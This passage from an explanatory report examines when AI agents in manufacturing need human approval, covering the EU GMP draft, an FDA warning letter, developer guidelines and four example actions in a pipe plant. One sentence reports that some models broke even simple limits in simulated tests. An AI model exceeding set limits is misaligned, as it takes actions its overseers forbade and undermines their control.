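- Any change to the model, the system around it or the process needs an assessment of whether to test it again.

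If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person will make the final decision, the draft also requires it to monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. The company may also have to review every output. Few other rules treat the reviewer as a part of the system that can fail. To comply, a company would have to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, a figure most plants currently assume.

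The ban on language models may not make it into the final text. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 instead. In between, the agency arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July because the comments suggested support for allowing generative AI. In the workshop's programme, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asks experts how well guardrails can limit invented data, how much human oversight would still be needed, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough.

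Even without the ban, language models wouldn't be easy to approve. Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that they would clash with the draft's other requirements. Nobody can prove that test data are independent of a training set whose contents they don't know, and a model may compose its explanation after it has produced the answer.

US inspectors have meanwhile applied existing quality rules to AI, without a new AI law. In April 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab for relying too heavily on AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality oversight, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. The law firm AGG, in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, reads the letter as requiring authorised people to review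 and clear AI output before a company uses it in drug manufacturing, which is in effect an approval gate.

### Instructions from model developers

Developers of language models also publish instructions for the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, says they should take special care with potentially destructive actions when working autonomously. It says that stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. When waiting would waste a lot of time, the model should look for an alternative, such as making its choice clear and reversible while it continues with other work. It should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden, or would forbid if asked.

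Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent should stay within the scope of autonomy it has agreed with its user. It should keep side effects small, prefer reversible steps, and check with the user before taking an action that could have harmful effects the user doesn't expect.

These instructions resemble a good approval policy, because they send a few serious actions to a person and let harmless ones through. They are also the only texts considered here that cover irreversible actions in general, whether the harm is physical or financial. But the developers implement them mainly through training, and in simulated tests some models broke even simple limits.

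A model can also fail to recognise which actions are irreversible. The pipe plant's agent may treat creating a draft order and releasing it to the supplier as similar calls to the purchasing software. The plant should explain the difference in the agent's instructions, even if separate credentials already enforce it.

### The four actions in the pipe plant

On Tuesday the pipe plant's agent could slow the extruder, resequence the jobs, order a pump repair or buy resin. The table applies the US process-safety rule and the EU rules to each action. None of these rules requires a person to approve the ordinary version of any of the four.

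| Action | Ordinary version | A version that could bring in a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slower extruder | 54 revolutions a minute, within the maker's range | The agent takes over a safety function, or its installation creates a new hazard |
| New job sequence | Jobs ordered by resin, colour and delivery date | Jobs assigned by each operator's past speed |
| Pump repair | The same type of bearing | A different type of bearing, in a plant with hazardous chemicals |
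| Resin purchase | The usual grade from an approved supplier | A new raw material, in a plant with hazardous chemicals |

Slowing the extruder comes closest to being regulated, because the machine can injure someone. The plant must keep its guards and trips working whoever sets the speed. The cyber agencies' advice to limit AI control without a person in the loop also applies to this action, but it isn't binding. The repair also falls under ordinary workplace-safety rules, which require someone to cut off and lock the power before a technician opens the pump. These rules protect the technician whether the agent or a planner wrote the order, but they don't cover whether the repair was necessary.

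An agent that resequences jobs can move into a different regulatory category without any visible change in its output. For example, a planner might give the agent each operator's past changeover times so that it can estimate the schedule more accurately. If the agent starts using those times to decide who does which job, the company may have created a high-risk system and may also have taken on the provider's duties.

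The ordinary resin purchase falls outside all the safety and AI rules described here, although it is the hardest of the four to undo. Those rules exist to prevent injuries, unfair treatment of workers and unsafe medicines, and an unnecessary truckload of resin causes none of these. The law mostly treats it as the company's own loss. If the company's shares trade on a US exchange, securities law requires internal controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. But that authorisation can be general, so a standing spending limit for the agent could meet the requirement without anyone approving the individual order.
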